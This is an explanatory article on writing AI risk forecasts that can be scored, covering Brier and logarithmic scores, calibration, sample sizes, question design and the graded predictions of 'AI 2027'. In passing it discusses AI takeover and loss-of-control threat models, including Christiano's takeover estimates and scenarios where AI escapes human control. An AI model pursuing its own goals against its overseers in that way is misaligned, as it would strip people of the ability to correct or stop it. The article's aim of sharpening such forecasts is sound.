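# How to write AI risk claims that can be scored when they resolve

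## What it means to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction means comparing it with what happened, using a rule published beforehand. Meteorologists have long scored forecasts of rain this way, and online forecasting platforms now do the same for predictions about elections, wars and new technology. Most claims about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) are not scored. They appear in the ordinary prose of essays, books, lectures and scenarios, and when their dates pass, readers disagree about whether they came true.

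In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training of AI systems from human feedback and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). To mark that warning right or wrong in November 2029, a reader would need an event, a date, a probability, a test for whether the event happened, and someone to apply the test.

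The claim has an approximate date, but the event is harder to pin down. Christiano defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots", and in which anyone who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private person trying to stop the US military. This is more careful than most such definitions, but it doesn't specify what an observer should look at. Two honest people could survey a 2029 in which AI runs much of the economy and nobody has tried to switch it off, and disagree about whether a takeover has occurred. Nobody has yet supplied a test to settle the question or named the person to apply it. The probability is also vague, since "high" might mean 20% or 90%. Christiano said the chance is "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible, which makes it a conditional forecast, void if development slows. *OpenAI board member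 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a week later he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%.

Even so, this is one of the better examples. In September, Christiano had written of a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI "in the very near term", which gives neither a number nor a date (quoted in Gibbs, 2026, *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*). A sceptic who replies that the danger is negligible, or decades off, needs to supply the same five things, because "negligible" is no easier to score than "high".

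### Scorable, falsifiable, true, useful

A claim is *scorable* when a resolver (a person, panel or program) can decide by a stated date whether the event happened. It is *falsifiable* when some possible observation would contradict it. It is *true* when the world is as the claim describes it, and *useful* when knowing whether it is true would change what somebody believes or does. People confuse these four terms, but a claim can have one of the properties and lack another.

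"No AI system will ever run a large company without human help" is falsifiable, since one company run that way would refute it, but there is no date on which it would count as having come true. A resolver can score "There is a 70% chance that an AI system will run a large company by the end of 2030" if "run" and "large" are defined, but neither outcome would contradict it, because a 70% forecast allows for both. "AI will change how wars are fought" may well be true, but nobody could say when to check it.

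A scorable claim can be false, or true but worthless. The forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021. It did not, so anyone who said it would was wrong. The Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, gives an example of the second kind: a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. It also describes the opposite case, a forecast of isolated thunderstorms that puts the storms in the wrong places. That forecast would score poorly on most standard measures, but it may be what a forecaster needs to issue a public warning.

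Making a claim scorable often makes it less useful. Metaculus tells question writers that "When will the United States collapse?" is a poor question, and suggests asking instead what score the country will receive in a named annual report on freedom in 2050. The replacement is clear, but it covers only part of what someone worried about collapse would want to know. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, treat this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They recommend a mix of questions that will certainly resolve but whose relevance to the danger is uncertain, and questions that plainly matter but may never resolve cleanly. For AI risk, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked experts to build networks of linked questions, chosen for how much their answers would help in answering the larger question.

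### From a forecast to a number

Once an event has resolved, a scoring rule turns the stated probability and the outcome into a number. The commonest rule comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that existing schemes tempted forecasters to hedge or to play the system, and proposed one that would give them no reason to. For a yes-or-no event the Brier score is

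(p − o)²

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens.

Older papers sometimes report figures twice as large because Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his scale ran from 0 to 2. On that scale, ten of the bureau's rain forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a forecaster who knew only that proportion would have said 30% each time and scored 0.42. On the 0-to-1 scale used here, those scores are 0.095 and 0.21.

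The squaring matters. With the plain distance between forecast and outcome as the penalty, a person who believes 70% would expect to lose 0.42 by saying so and only 0.30 by saying 100%, so the rule would pay for exaggeration. As the lecture notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) set out, a rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what he or she believes. The Brier score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. For a 70% forecast that is −ln 0.7 = 0.36 if the event happens and −ln 0.3 = 1.20 if it does not. (Some platforms drop the minus sign, so that higher is better.)

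| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, it does not | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.000001 | 0.998 | 0.001 | 6.9 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge at extreme probabilities. A forecaster who is wrong at 99.9% does hardly worse on the Brier score than one who is wrong at 99%. On the logarithmic score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* points out, moving from 99% to 99.9% loses 2.3 points if the forecast is wrong and gains 0.009 if it is right. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty on the logarithmic score.

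Much of the argument about AI risk concerns small probabilities of very large events, so the choice of scoring rule matters. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a hypothetical test with 50 questions about events that have even odds and 50 about rare events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster with perfect foresight about the rare events and none about the even-odds events averages about 0.125 on the Brier score, where lower is better. A forecaster with no special knowledge of the rare events but moderate skill on the even-odds events does better, averaging about 0.10. The paper recommends reporting both scores, along with calibration.

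### Calibration and the likelihood ratio

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events happen. If a writer assigns 70% to each of twenty claims and fourteen come true, the writer is well calibrated at 70%; if only nine come true, the writer is overconfident. Brier compared stated probabilities with outcomes for 85 rain forecasts and concluded that the forecaster should adjust his probability scale.

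A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) produced 1,499 questions about news, business and politics, of which 29% resolved yes. A forecaster who answered 29% to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.21. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the AI models they tested, scored a better 0.134 by separating likely events from unlikely ones. Calibration has a more basic drawback for long-form AI predictions, because it can only be measured across many forecasts and few essayists publish that many.

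The likelihood ratio for a single observation is its probability on one view divided by its probability on another. Suppose one person puts the chance of an AI takeover within a year at 10% and another puts it at 1%, the two figures that Christiano contrasted. If there is a takeover, the ratio is 0.10/0.01, or 10 to 1 in favour of the first. If the year passes without one, it is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1 in favour of the second. A reader who began undecided between the two should then move from 50% to about 52% in the sceptic's favour, which is far too small a change to justify saying that the worriers have been refuted. Ratios from independent observations multiply, so if both people kept the same estimates each year, it would take about 24 years without a takeover to favour the sceptic by 10 to 1.

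The difference between two forecasters' logarithmic scores on a question is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between their forecasts.

### Why one outcome says little

Bosse and colleagues say that forecasting needs an unusually large amount of data because the right answer to a question is a probability, but each question resolves only once, as yes or no.

Suppose that every event on a long list has a true chance of 70%. Ana says 70% each time and Ben says 60%. When an event happens, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben 0.16, so Ana gains 0.07 on Ben. When it does not, Ana scores 0.49 and Ben 0.36, and Ben gains 0.13. Ana's average lead per question is therefore

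0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.049 − 0.039 = 0.010.

*A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) shows that, in general, a forecaster who says q when the true chance is p has an expected score of p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from the randomness of the events and is the same for every forecaster. Only the second depends on the forecaster, and here it is zero for Ana and 0.1² = 0.01 for Ben.

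Against that small lead stands a good deal of noise. On any single question the lead is either +0.07 or −0.13, two values 0.20 apart, so its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.092. Averaged over n independent questions, the lead has a standard error of 0.092/√n. By convention statisticians begin to take a difference seriously at about two standard errors, and Ana's expected lead gets there when

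0.010 = 2 × 0.092/√n, which gives √n ≈ 18.3 and n ≈ 340.

Even with 340 questions, Ana has only about a 50% chance of showing a lead that large, because luck pushes the observed figure below its average half the time. For an 80% chance, she needs about 680 questions. On a single question, Ben beats her 30% of the time.

All this assumes that Ana and Ben answer the same questions, so that an unlucky event hurts both and much of the luck cancels. For the same reason, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) compares forecasters by their difference on each question rather than by their separate averages. If Ana and Ben had answered different questions, each with the same 70% chance, the figure of 340 would rise to about 1,700 for each of them. An author and a critic who never predict the same events have the same problem or a worse one.

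A contest needs many questions before its scores can separate skill from luck. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) derives a rule of thumb for forecasters whose probabilities typically differ by 0.1: over 100 questions, the gap in their mean Brier scores must exceed 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. In one contest that the paper describes, the winning margin was 0.002. *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020) simulated the results of a 64-match forecasting contest, assuming that the winner's forecasts had been exactly right. The winner came first in only 28% of the runs and would have needed about 576 matches for a 95% chance of coming first. *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, by the company FutureSearch, puts the number of hard questions needed to tell a good forecaster from a great one at over a thousand.

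Scores are even less reliable for identifying the best forecaster when there are many forecasters. Aldous simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, the best of them nearly perfect. The winner was most often around the hundredth most accurate, and the very best contestants never won. These contestants gave almost the same answers and so got almost the same score, while a few of the many slightly worse contestants happened to err in the direction that events took and scored higher. Hundreds of people have published views on the future of AI, and the one who looks most prescient in hindsight may also have been lucky rather than the most accurate.

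Independence is the assumption that AI claims are least likely to meet, because many of them can depend on the same thing, such as how fast AI improves. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* notes that correlated questions shrink the effective sample. If the outcomes have an average correlation of just 0.1, 340 questions carry about as much information as ten independent ones, and adding more questions will never raise that above ten.

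When one of two forecasters correctly gives a probability of p and the other is off by d, the number of questions needed to tell who is right is 16p(1 − p)/d², so it falls with the square of their disagreement. If Ben had said 30% where Ana said 70%, about 21 independent questions would have been enough. People who disagree about AI risk will therefore learn most, and soonest, from events to which they assign very different probabilities.

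### Three families of claim

Events that would settle a claim are easier to find for some claims than for others. Claims about *capabilities* concern what AI systems will be able to do, and by when. In the interview *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano gave perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. Claims about *takeoff* concern how long AI takes to go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and what happens along the way. Christiano thought it quite likely that people would become unable to control the systems they were building at some point during a rapid takeoff. Claims about *alignment* concern how hard it is to get an AI system to have the aims and behaviour its developers intend. One example is Christiano's view that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.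 Capabilities can at least be tested. The speed of a takeoff depends on which start and end points an observer chooses, and an AI system's aims have to be inferred from its behaviour, which different aims could produce.

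## How forecasting platforms write and resolve questions

Forecasting platforms have had the same trouble with questions about AI systems' goals. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* give "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that would be great to answer but is hard to resolve, because it is unclear what counts as a goal or how to tell one type of goal from another.

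The question does poorly on the clairvoyance test, which Metaculus credits to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his long studies of expert forecasting. Under this test, a question needs rewording if even someone who could see the future could not say for certain whether the event happened. As with the question about a US collapse, the remedy is to ask something narrower, and Metaculus recommends asking several such questions to explore one theme.

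### Writing a question

In the claim "An AI system will run a large company by the end of 2030", the clairvoyant would have trouble with "run", because a chief executive who signs whatever an AI model drafts might or might not still be running the company. The writer has to choose something an observer could check, such as whether an AI system set the company's budgets, prices and hiring plans for twelve consecutive months without any person overruling it.

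"Large" needs a number and a unit, say annual revenue of at least a billion US dollars. Inflation erodes such thresholds, so Metaculus, in its checklist for moderators, prefers inflation-adjusted figures for questions lasting ten years or more. The deadline needs a time zone, and the writer must say whether the twelve months have to end by the deadline or only begin by it. Companies publish their accounts months after the year closes, so the question also needs a later date, perhaps July 1, 2031, for looking up the answer.

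The company's audited annual report would be a natural source, but naming a source can make it unclear whether people are forecasting the event or the source's report of it. According to the Metaculus checklist, a question about when the World Health Organization will declare a pandemic over is about the organisation, while a question about whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record "according to NASA" is about the temperature. Metaculus assumes that the true answer counts unless the question's author says otherwise. This matters a good deal for the company question, because a company may prefer not to publish how much it leaves to a machine.

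The checklist also warns against questions that depend on someone saying particular words, such as when a losing candidate will concede, because people under pressure choose vaguer words. The question "When will a leading AI company announce that it has built artificial general intelligence?" has the same weakness.

The source used to resolve a question can also disappear. Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, has run several markets on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks language models by users' votes. The rules in Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has top AI model end of June?* switch to another source if the leaderboard closes permanently, but those in Accrue's *Will any AI model reach ___ Overall Arena Score by December 31?* resolve the market to No. The price in the second market therefore depends partly on how likely traders think the leaderboard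 is to close. A trader who sees a 10% chance that it will close before any model reaches the score, and a 60% chance that a model will reach the score otherwise, should value a one-dollar Yes contract at 54 cents.

Next, the writer can't foresee every edge case, but can decide how the likelier ones resolve before anyone has a stake in them. For example, a trading firm with three employees could have a billion dollars in revenue, or a board might keep a veto over the AI system and never use it. The Polymarket rules for the top AI model end with an arbitrary but unambiguous tie-break by alphabetical order, which puts Google ahead of xAI.

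Last, the writer should say when the question will be annulled. An annulled question resolves neither Yes nor No, and forecasters usually get no points or get their money back. Gil, in *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, notes that the risk of annulment puts people off forecasting at all. Augur, a prediction market, let traders insure themselves by buying a contract that paid out on annulment, but scammers had profited from an older version of Augur by creating invalid questions on purpose. For the company question, the writer has to choose what happens if public documents don't reveal who made the decisions. Resolving it No would favour the sceptic, a bias that annulling it would avoid.

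### Six ways for a question to fail

Parallel Forecast, a project that built shared tools for AI forecasting, compiled a dictionary of technical terms and a list of common mistakes. The list, in *Best practices for question writing*, begins with ambiguity, such as using "AGI" in a question without defining it. The dictionary was meant to help prevent this. Under Parallel Forecast's *Guidelines*, each entry should have a definition with examples and non-examples. Forecasters can cite a numbered version, so that later revisions do not change what an old forecast meant, and they mark a word with a caret when they depart from its definition. The guidelines also recommend linking to archived copies of web pages, in case the originals change.

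A question can define its terms and still be underspecified, meaning that some possible outcomes have no assigned answer. In Parallel Forecast's example, a question resolves Yes if a reputable journal article finds that commercial speech recognition makes fewer errors than people do. If an article finds that the software is better in some settings and worse in most, the criteria don't determine how the question resolves.

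A spurious resolution is one that follows the criteria but has little to do with what the writer wanted to know. Someone worried about governments taking control of AI might ask whether a state will nationalise an AI lab by 2024. If the US government took over Ford for its car factories, the answer could be Yes, because Ford had a self-driving research division.

Trivial pathways are harder to spot, because the question names the right event. Parallel Forecast discusses a question about when an AI system will play Angry Birds at a superhuman level without hardcoded knowledge. The writer presumably wanted to learn about progress in physical reasoning, but few researchers were competing at Angry Birds, so the answer depended mainly on whether a competent team would try. The company question has the same problem, because a firm might give an AI system control of its budget as a publicity stunt,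 or hold back for legal reasons long after such systems were good enough.

Badly chosen thresholds make a question less useful. Asking when machines will be able to do 100% of jobs may produce a much later date than asking about 99.999%, because a few odd occupations are hard to automate for uninteresting reasons. Asking whether global investment in AI research would stay below $100 trillion in 2020 was pointless, since everyone knew it would. Parallel Forecast suggests that thresholds between about $30 billion and $100 billion might have been worth asking about.

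Finally, a question may give forecasters the wrong incentives. A forecaster asked whether the world will end in 2024 does best by entering the lowest probability the platform allows, whatever they believe, because nobody would survive to be rewarded for a higher one. Forecasters can also interfere with the outcome. Gil mentions a market on how often the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, during which someone tipped him a couple of hundred dollars on a live stream and offered more. Similarly, an AI company employee who has bet money on a leaderboard market might be able to influence the result by delaying a release.

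### A bet on cultured meat

In November 2016 Michael Dickens offered to bet that restaurants would soon be serving meat grown from animal cells, and Buck Shlegeris accepted. The terms are in the comments under Dickens (2016), *Where I Am Donating in 2016*. Dickens would win if, by the end of 2021, a restaurant "regularly" sold a dish made mainly of cultured meat or another cultured animal product for under $100. Shlegeris put up $2,800 against Dickens's $2,000, so the bet was good for Dickens if his chance of winning was above 2,000/4,800, or about 42%.

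The two had agreed on a product, a price and a deadline, but they had not defined "regularly", "restaurant" or "sells", or named an arbiter.

These gaps mattered by November 2020. Supermeat, an Israeli company, had opened a test kitchen to the public but was not yet charging for its cultured chicken. *Cultured meat predictions were overly optimistic* records that a private members' club in Singapore began selling nuggets made of about 70% cultured chicken on December 19, for S$23 (about $17). Eat Just, which made the nuggets, lost money on them. It was debatable whether a members' club was a restaurant and how long it had to keep selling the dish. Gil adds that "regularly" and "by" could refer to the period just before the deadline or to any period before it.

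Two days after the first sale, Linch Zhang announced that he had agreed with both men to act as arbiter. Under his working definition, a restaurant had to sell at least three such meals a week for at least four weeks in a row before the end of 2021. On February 26, 2021, he ruled that Dickens had won. Metaculus' *A restaurant serving cultured meat by 2021?* (2017), whose headline omitted "regularly", has a resolution date of December 19, the day of the first sale.

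According to Gil, the judge was still not certain afterwards that the ruling was correct. By October 2021 the club had taken the nuggets off the menu because of production delays, so Shlegeris would have had a decent case if the bet had been about the weeks just before the deadline. Zhang had also chosen his definition after seeing the event it would apply to. This worked because both bettors trusted him, but an arbiter who did the same in a public dispute about AI risk would probably be accused of choosing the winner.

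### Who resolves

On Metaculus, only staff can resolve questions. They have no stake in the answer and can apply the same policies across thousands of questions. Because their time is limited, Metaculus rejects questions that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the question is important enough to justify the work. A question about whether an AI company lost control of a system during an internal test could easily take longer.

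An expert council can judge questions that can't be resolved from the public record. Parallel Forecast set up an AI Forecasting Resolution Council of volunteer researchers with technical expertise, partly to deal with trivial pathways. Suppose that in 2000 someone predicted that by 2020 an AI system would reach a superhuman level at the board game Othello purely by playing against itself. The methods existed by 2020, but if nobody had built the system, a strict reading would count the prediction as wrong. A council could instead judge whether a competent team could have built it. One of Parallel Forecast's own questions would resolve Yes if a neural network scored at least 70% on a named set of school mathematics problems, or if the council thought it 95% likely that a competent lab could build one that did.

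The drawback is that forecasters now have to predict what a panel will think. Gil argues that this is a serious problem only when the panel's decisions are hard to predict. They may well be hard to predict on AI risk, because many of the people qualified to judge have already taken a public position or work for a company with an interest in the answer.

Polymarket settles disputes by a vote. According to The Defiant's *$85M Polymarket dispute over Strategy's May Bitcoin sale puts UMA's token-voting oracle*, someone proposes an outcome, which others can challenge twice before the question goes to holders of a digital token called UMA. A Wall Street Journal investigation found that in most disputed markets, more than half the votes came from the ten largest wallets. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the result. A voter who stands to gain from one outcome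 is a poor judge of what the criteria mean. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) put the trading volume in disputed Polymarket events at $972 million.

Language models are the newest kind of resolver. Bosse and colleagues used them both to write and to resolve the 1,499 questions described earlier. AI agents with web access drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 news articles and company forecasts, and added precise criteria. Other agents kept only the drafts they rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and "very certainly" resolvable by an AI system. After duplicates were removed, about 11% of the drafts remained, all due to resolve between mid-October and the end of December 2025.

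In January 2026 three agents running Gemini 3 Pro resolved each question separately. They disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 settled those. A human expert then checked 100 questions chosen at random and found four errors. The system had recorded one Yes that should have been No, one No that should have been Yes, and two answers to questions that it should have annulled. The researchers used this sample to estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

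They also estimated that about 3.9% of the questions needed annulling, compared with about 8% historically on Metaculus. This is weak evidence of a lower rate, because the estimate rests on three bad questions in a sample of 100, and its plausible range of 1.1% to 8.4% includes the Metaculus figure. Human forecasters who reviewed 149 of the questions rejected 8.1% as ambiguous or otherwise flawed.

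The models had most trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations linked to Venezuela to a sanctions list. Answering it meant searching a database, but the Gemini agents relied on web searches and got it wrong. On another question, about grants listed on a government web page during a certain period, Gemini looked only at the current page, while Opus sometimes found archived copies from the right dates. Gemini also tended not to annul questions, and all five of the system's annulments came from Opus.

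Even a few resolution errors make it harder to tell forecasters apart. With perfect resolution, Ana needs about 340 questions for her expected lead over Ben to be distinguishable from luck. If a resolver records the wrong outcome for 2% of questions, as happened in the expert's sample, she needs about 480. At 5%, she needs about 970.

An error rate of about 5% is good enough for many purposes, and the human expert took 13 minutes on average to resolve a question by hand. But the models had already discarded any question that looked hard to resolve, and the remaining questions were mostly about regulation, markets, diplomacy and the courts. None of the twelve topics was AI. The error rate is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would judge whether an AI system had pursued its own aims.

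### The letter and the spirit

In June 2026 Polymarket traders were arguing over a $345 million market on peace with Iran. Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that the contract required a "permanent" peace, and that an interim agreement might not qualify. An interim deal looks like a No under the contract's literal wording, but a trader who had bet on the fighting ending could reasonably feel cheated.

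Gil describes an older case in which the wording of the rules was clearer. The betting exchange Tradesports ran a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date, and the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched a missile, but the department refused to confirm the details on security grounds, so the exchange settled the contract as No. Its spokesman said traders were "obligated to be familiar with the rules" before placing an order. Metaculus would probably have resolved the same question as Yes, because its default policy puts the true answer ahead of the named source.

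As Gil points out, who loses from such a gap depends on whether forecasters foresee it. The Tradesports traders apparently did not, so they lost money, but their prices gave other people a sensible forecast of the chance of a launch. If the traders had foreseen the department's silence, their prices would have reflected it and misled anyone using them to judge that chance.

The AI markets on Polymarket carry this second risk. Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December?* reproduces one market's rules, which define the "top" model as the one with the highest Chatbot Arena score at noon Eastern Time on December 31, 2025, with the leaderboard's style adjustment on. An experienced trader knows this and forecasts the leaderboard, but someone who sees only the headline and a price may think traders have judged which company has the most capable AI. A model could win users' votes and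 still be worse than a rival at programming or science. The Metaculus checklist for moderators includes making sure that a headline says neither more nor less than the criteria.

Gil argues for leaving some room for the spirit of a question because precise wording sometimes misses the point, and a trusted arbiter can then resolve the question as intended. For AI risk, it is hard to find an arbiter whom both sides will trust after the outcome is known. Someone who predicted disaster and someone who scoffed at it will probably remember the spirit of the claim differently.

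It seems safer to resolve a question by its literal wording wherever that gives an answer, even an annoying one, and to state the question's purpose and name an arbiter in advance for cases the wording doesn't cover. Under that rule, the Tradesports contract would still settle as No, and the question about the top AI model would still resolve according to the leaderboard. The arbiter would have had to decide what "regularly" meant in the cultured-meat bet, but Dickens and Shlegeris would have chosen that person in 2016, four years before the nuggets went on sale in Singapore.

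## Why long-form AI predictions resist scoring

Dickens and Shlegeris had trouble with a few undefined words in a one-sentence bet. An essay or scenario can contain hundreds of sentences about the future. Its writer rarely says which are predictions or what would count as each one coming true, so whoever grades the text later has to decide both.

Much of this grading has focused on two texts about AI. *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 essay by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do an AI researcher's job, by 2027. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes a story with dated events in which AI systems automate coding and then AI research, and reach superintelligence by the end of 2027. It came from the AI Futures Project, a research group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI employee. Both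 texts are far more specific than most writing about AI risk, so the faults graders found in them are probably worse elsewhere.

### Words in place of numbers

In March 1951 the US intelligence agencies issued an estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that had worked on the estimate, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was startled, because his staff had thought the phrase meant an attack was much less likely than that. Kent then asked his fellow board members what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance of an attack.

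The attack did not happen, so on the Brier score a board member who meant 20% would get 0.04 and one who meant 80% would get 0.64, even though the whole board had agreed to the same sentence.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certain" meant 93% (±6 points), "probable" meant 75% (±12), "chances about even" meant 50% (±10), "probably not" meant 30% (±10), and "almost certainly not" meant 7% (±5). They reserved "possible" for events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned qualifiers such as "serious" in front of it. The table has no phrase for a 15% chance, and Christiano's 10% chance of an AI takeover within a year would count as "almost certainly not", which is a strange way to describe that much risk of catastrophe.

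Some colleagues, whom Kent called the poets, thought he was giving language a false precision. They also pointed out that many readers would take away only a general impression, however carefully he chose his words. Kent admitted this was true and deplored it. His table never became the standard. Wark surveyed what people understood by words for likelihood in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* and found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement about the rest.

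Sceptics about AI use vague words too. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) forecast that AI would not "substantially speed up" software projects and that language models would still be "very stupid". The first forecast came with a checkable example, that nobody would be making games of 2025 quality in a single month by July 2027, but the second has no test. One member of the *AI 2027* team replied to the list, agreeing with most of it as a median forecast. The reply disputed the claim that AI still couldn't tell novel funny jokes, since it might already be able to. It left open whether AI could write "clever prose", because the answer depended on how one operationalised the phrase, so two people on opposite sides of the argument could not tell whether they disagreed on that item.

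Scenarios usually drop even the probability words. "OpenBrain finishes training Agent-1" states an event in the present tense without indicating how likely the writer thinks it is. Words about frequency also make predictions hard to score. *AI 2027* has companies "frequently" updating their models by late 2025, and its creators later judged that this had happened. One reader had taken "frequently" to mean retraining every day or week and would have graded the prediction a B or B-minus.

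### Dates, invented companies and safe bets

In one of Kent's examples, a briefing officer reports that a foreign power could lengthen the runways at a new airfield, and that "sooner or later they probably will". Such a forecast may come true, but it can never be scored as false because it has no date.

Whether a prediction counts as correct can depend on its deadline. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, closes each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. In 2018 its writers predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. They marked this as a miss in 2019. By 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls, so the writers could have claimed a success without the one-year limit.

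When a forecast is about an invented company, the grader also has to choose which real company to compare it with. To avoid singling out a real firm, *AI 2027* makes the leader a fictional company called OpenBrain, with rivals three to nine months behind. When the project later graded itself, it compared OpenBrain's revenue and valuation with OpenAI's, but took the best score on a programming test from an Anthropic model. This is defensible because OpenBrain stands for whichever company is ahead. But if different companies lead on different measures, a composite of their best results will look closer to the forecast than any one company does. The project put the real lead at zero to two months. A reader objected that no company was clearly ahead any more, and asked how the project could grade the claim without saying which company it meant.

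Some statements in a long-form prediction were already true when the writer made them. *AI 2027* has a long passage under "Late 2025" on how companies train a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour. The project acknowledged that this was already happening in April 2025 and that it was an easy prediction. Such passages help readers who are new to the subject, but they can inflate a score. Someone who gets eight out of twelve real predictions right has a hit rate of 67%. If a grader also counts eight statements that were true from the start, the rate rises to 80%. A grader reading the text years later may not know which statements were already true.

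### Ten likely steps

Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and its writer gives each an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. For the whole story to be as likely as not, each step would need a probability of about 93%.

The story can still be the writer's best guess. If the ten steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of happening, the full story has about an 11% chance, which is higher than that of any other single version. A version in which one particular step fails and the other nine happen has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 2.7%. But there are ten versions with exactly one failure, and together they have a 27% chance. On average the writer should expect two failures, so a critic who finds one has learned very little. The writer also has a 68% chance of getting at least eight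 steps right, and may be tempted to treat that success as a sign that the remaining steps will happen too.

The steps in real scenarios depend on one another. A play-money market, *Which "AI 2027" predictions will be right by Late 2026?*, put 70% on the leading company's revenue reaching $45 billion, 67% on a shift in the mainstream view of AI, 57% on a very large training run, 45% on AI that can do everything a computer science degree teaches, and 13% on China nationalising AI research. If these events were independent, the chance of all five would be 1.6%. If they tended to happen together, the chance would be higher, but it could not exceed 13%, the chance of the least likely event.

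Manuel, in *AI 2027*, a post introducing the scenario to other readers, quoted its creators as calling it their "best guess" about the effects of superhuman AI. But in the reply to the sceptic's list, one of them put it at roughly the 80th percentile for speed, which means about a 20% chance that things would move that fast or faster. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, reported that Eli Lifland's median date for a superhuman AI coder had been 2030, while the scenario's date was March 2027. If such a coder arrives in 2030, the scenario will have been about three years too early even though Lifland's median was right.

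A story in which AI escapes human control can be unlikely even if its ending is likely, because AI could escape by a route that nobody wrote down. The same arithmetic applies to sceptics, whose forecasts also combine several claims. The blog Second Thoughts summarised the view of AI as a "normal technology" as three expectations: that success on benchmarks will struggle to carry over to real work, that adoption will be slow, and that AI won't develop radically superhuman abilities. If each has an independent 80% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right is 51%. One reader objected that AI still wouldn't be a normal technology even if all three held.

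### The grades for *AI 2027*

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) gave each quantitative prediction a "pace of progress" multiplier, which measures how fast the world is moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A multiplier of 1 means the world is on schedule, 2 means it is moving twice as fast, and 0.5 means half as fast. If something takes ten months to reach a level that the scenario reached in six, its multiplier is 0.6.

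| Measure | *AI 2027* | What the project found |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | Best score 74.5%; 81% by the end of the year |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| 80% time horizon for coding | Two different curves | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
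| Speed-up of AI research from using AI | Rising through 2025 | Late-2025 level close to the project's original figure for early 2025 |
| Largest training run | Growing | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

The headline figure was about 65%. The project grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across those, which gave between 58% and 66% depending on the method. Taken individually, the predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. These figures were higher because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace. The project thought that giving compute nearly half the weight, as the simple average did, was too much, because its main uncertainty was about what a given amount of compute would achieve.

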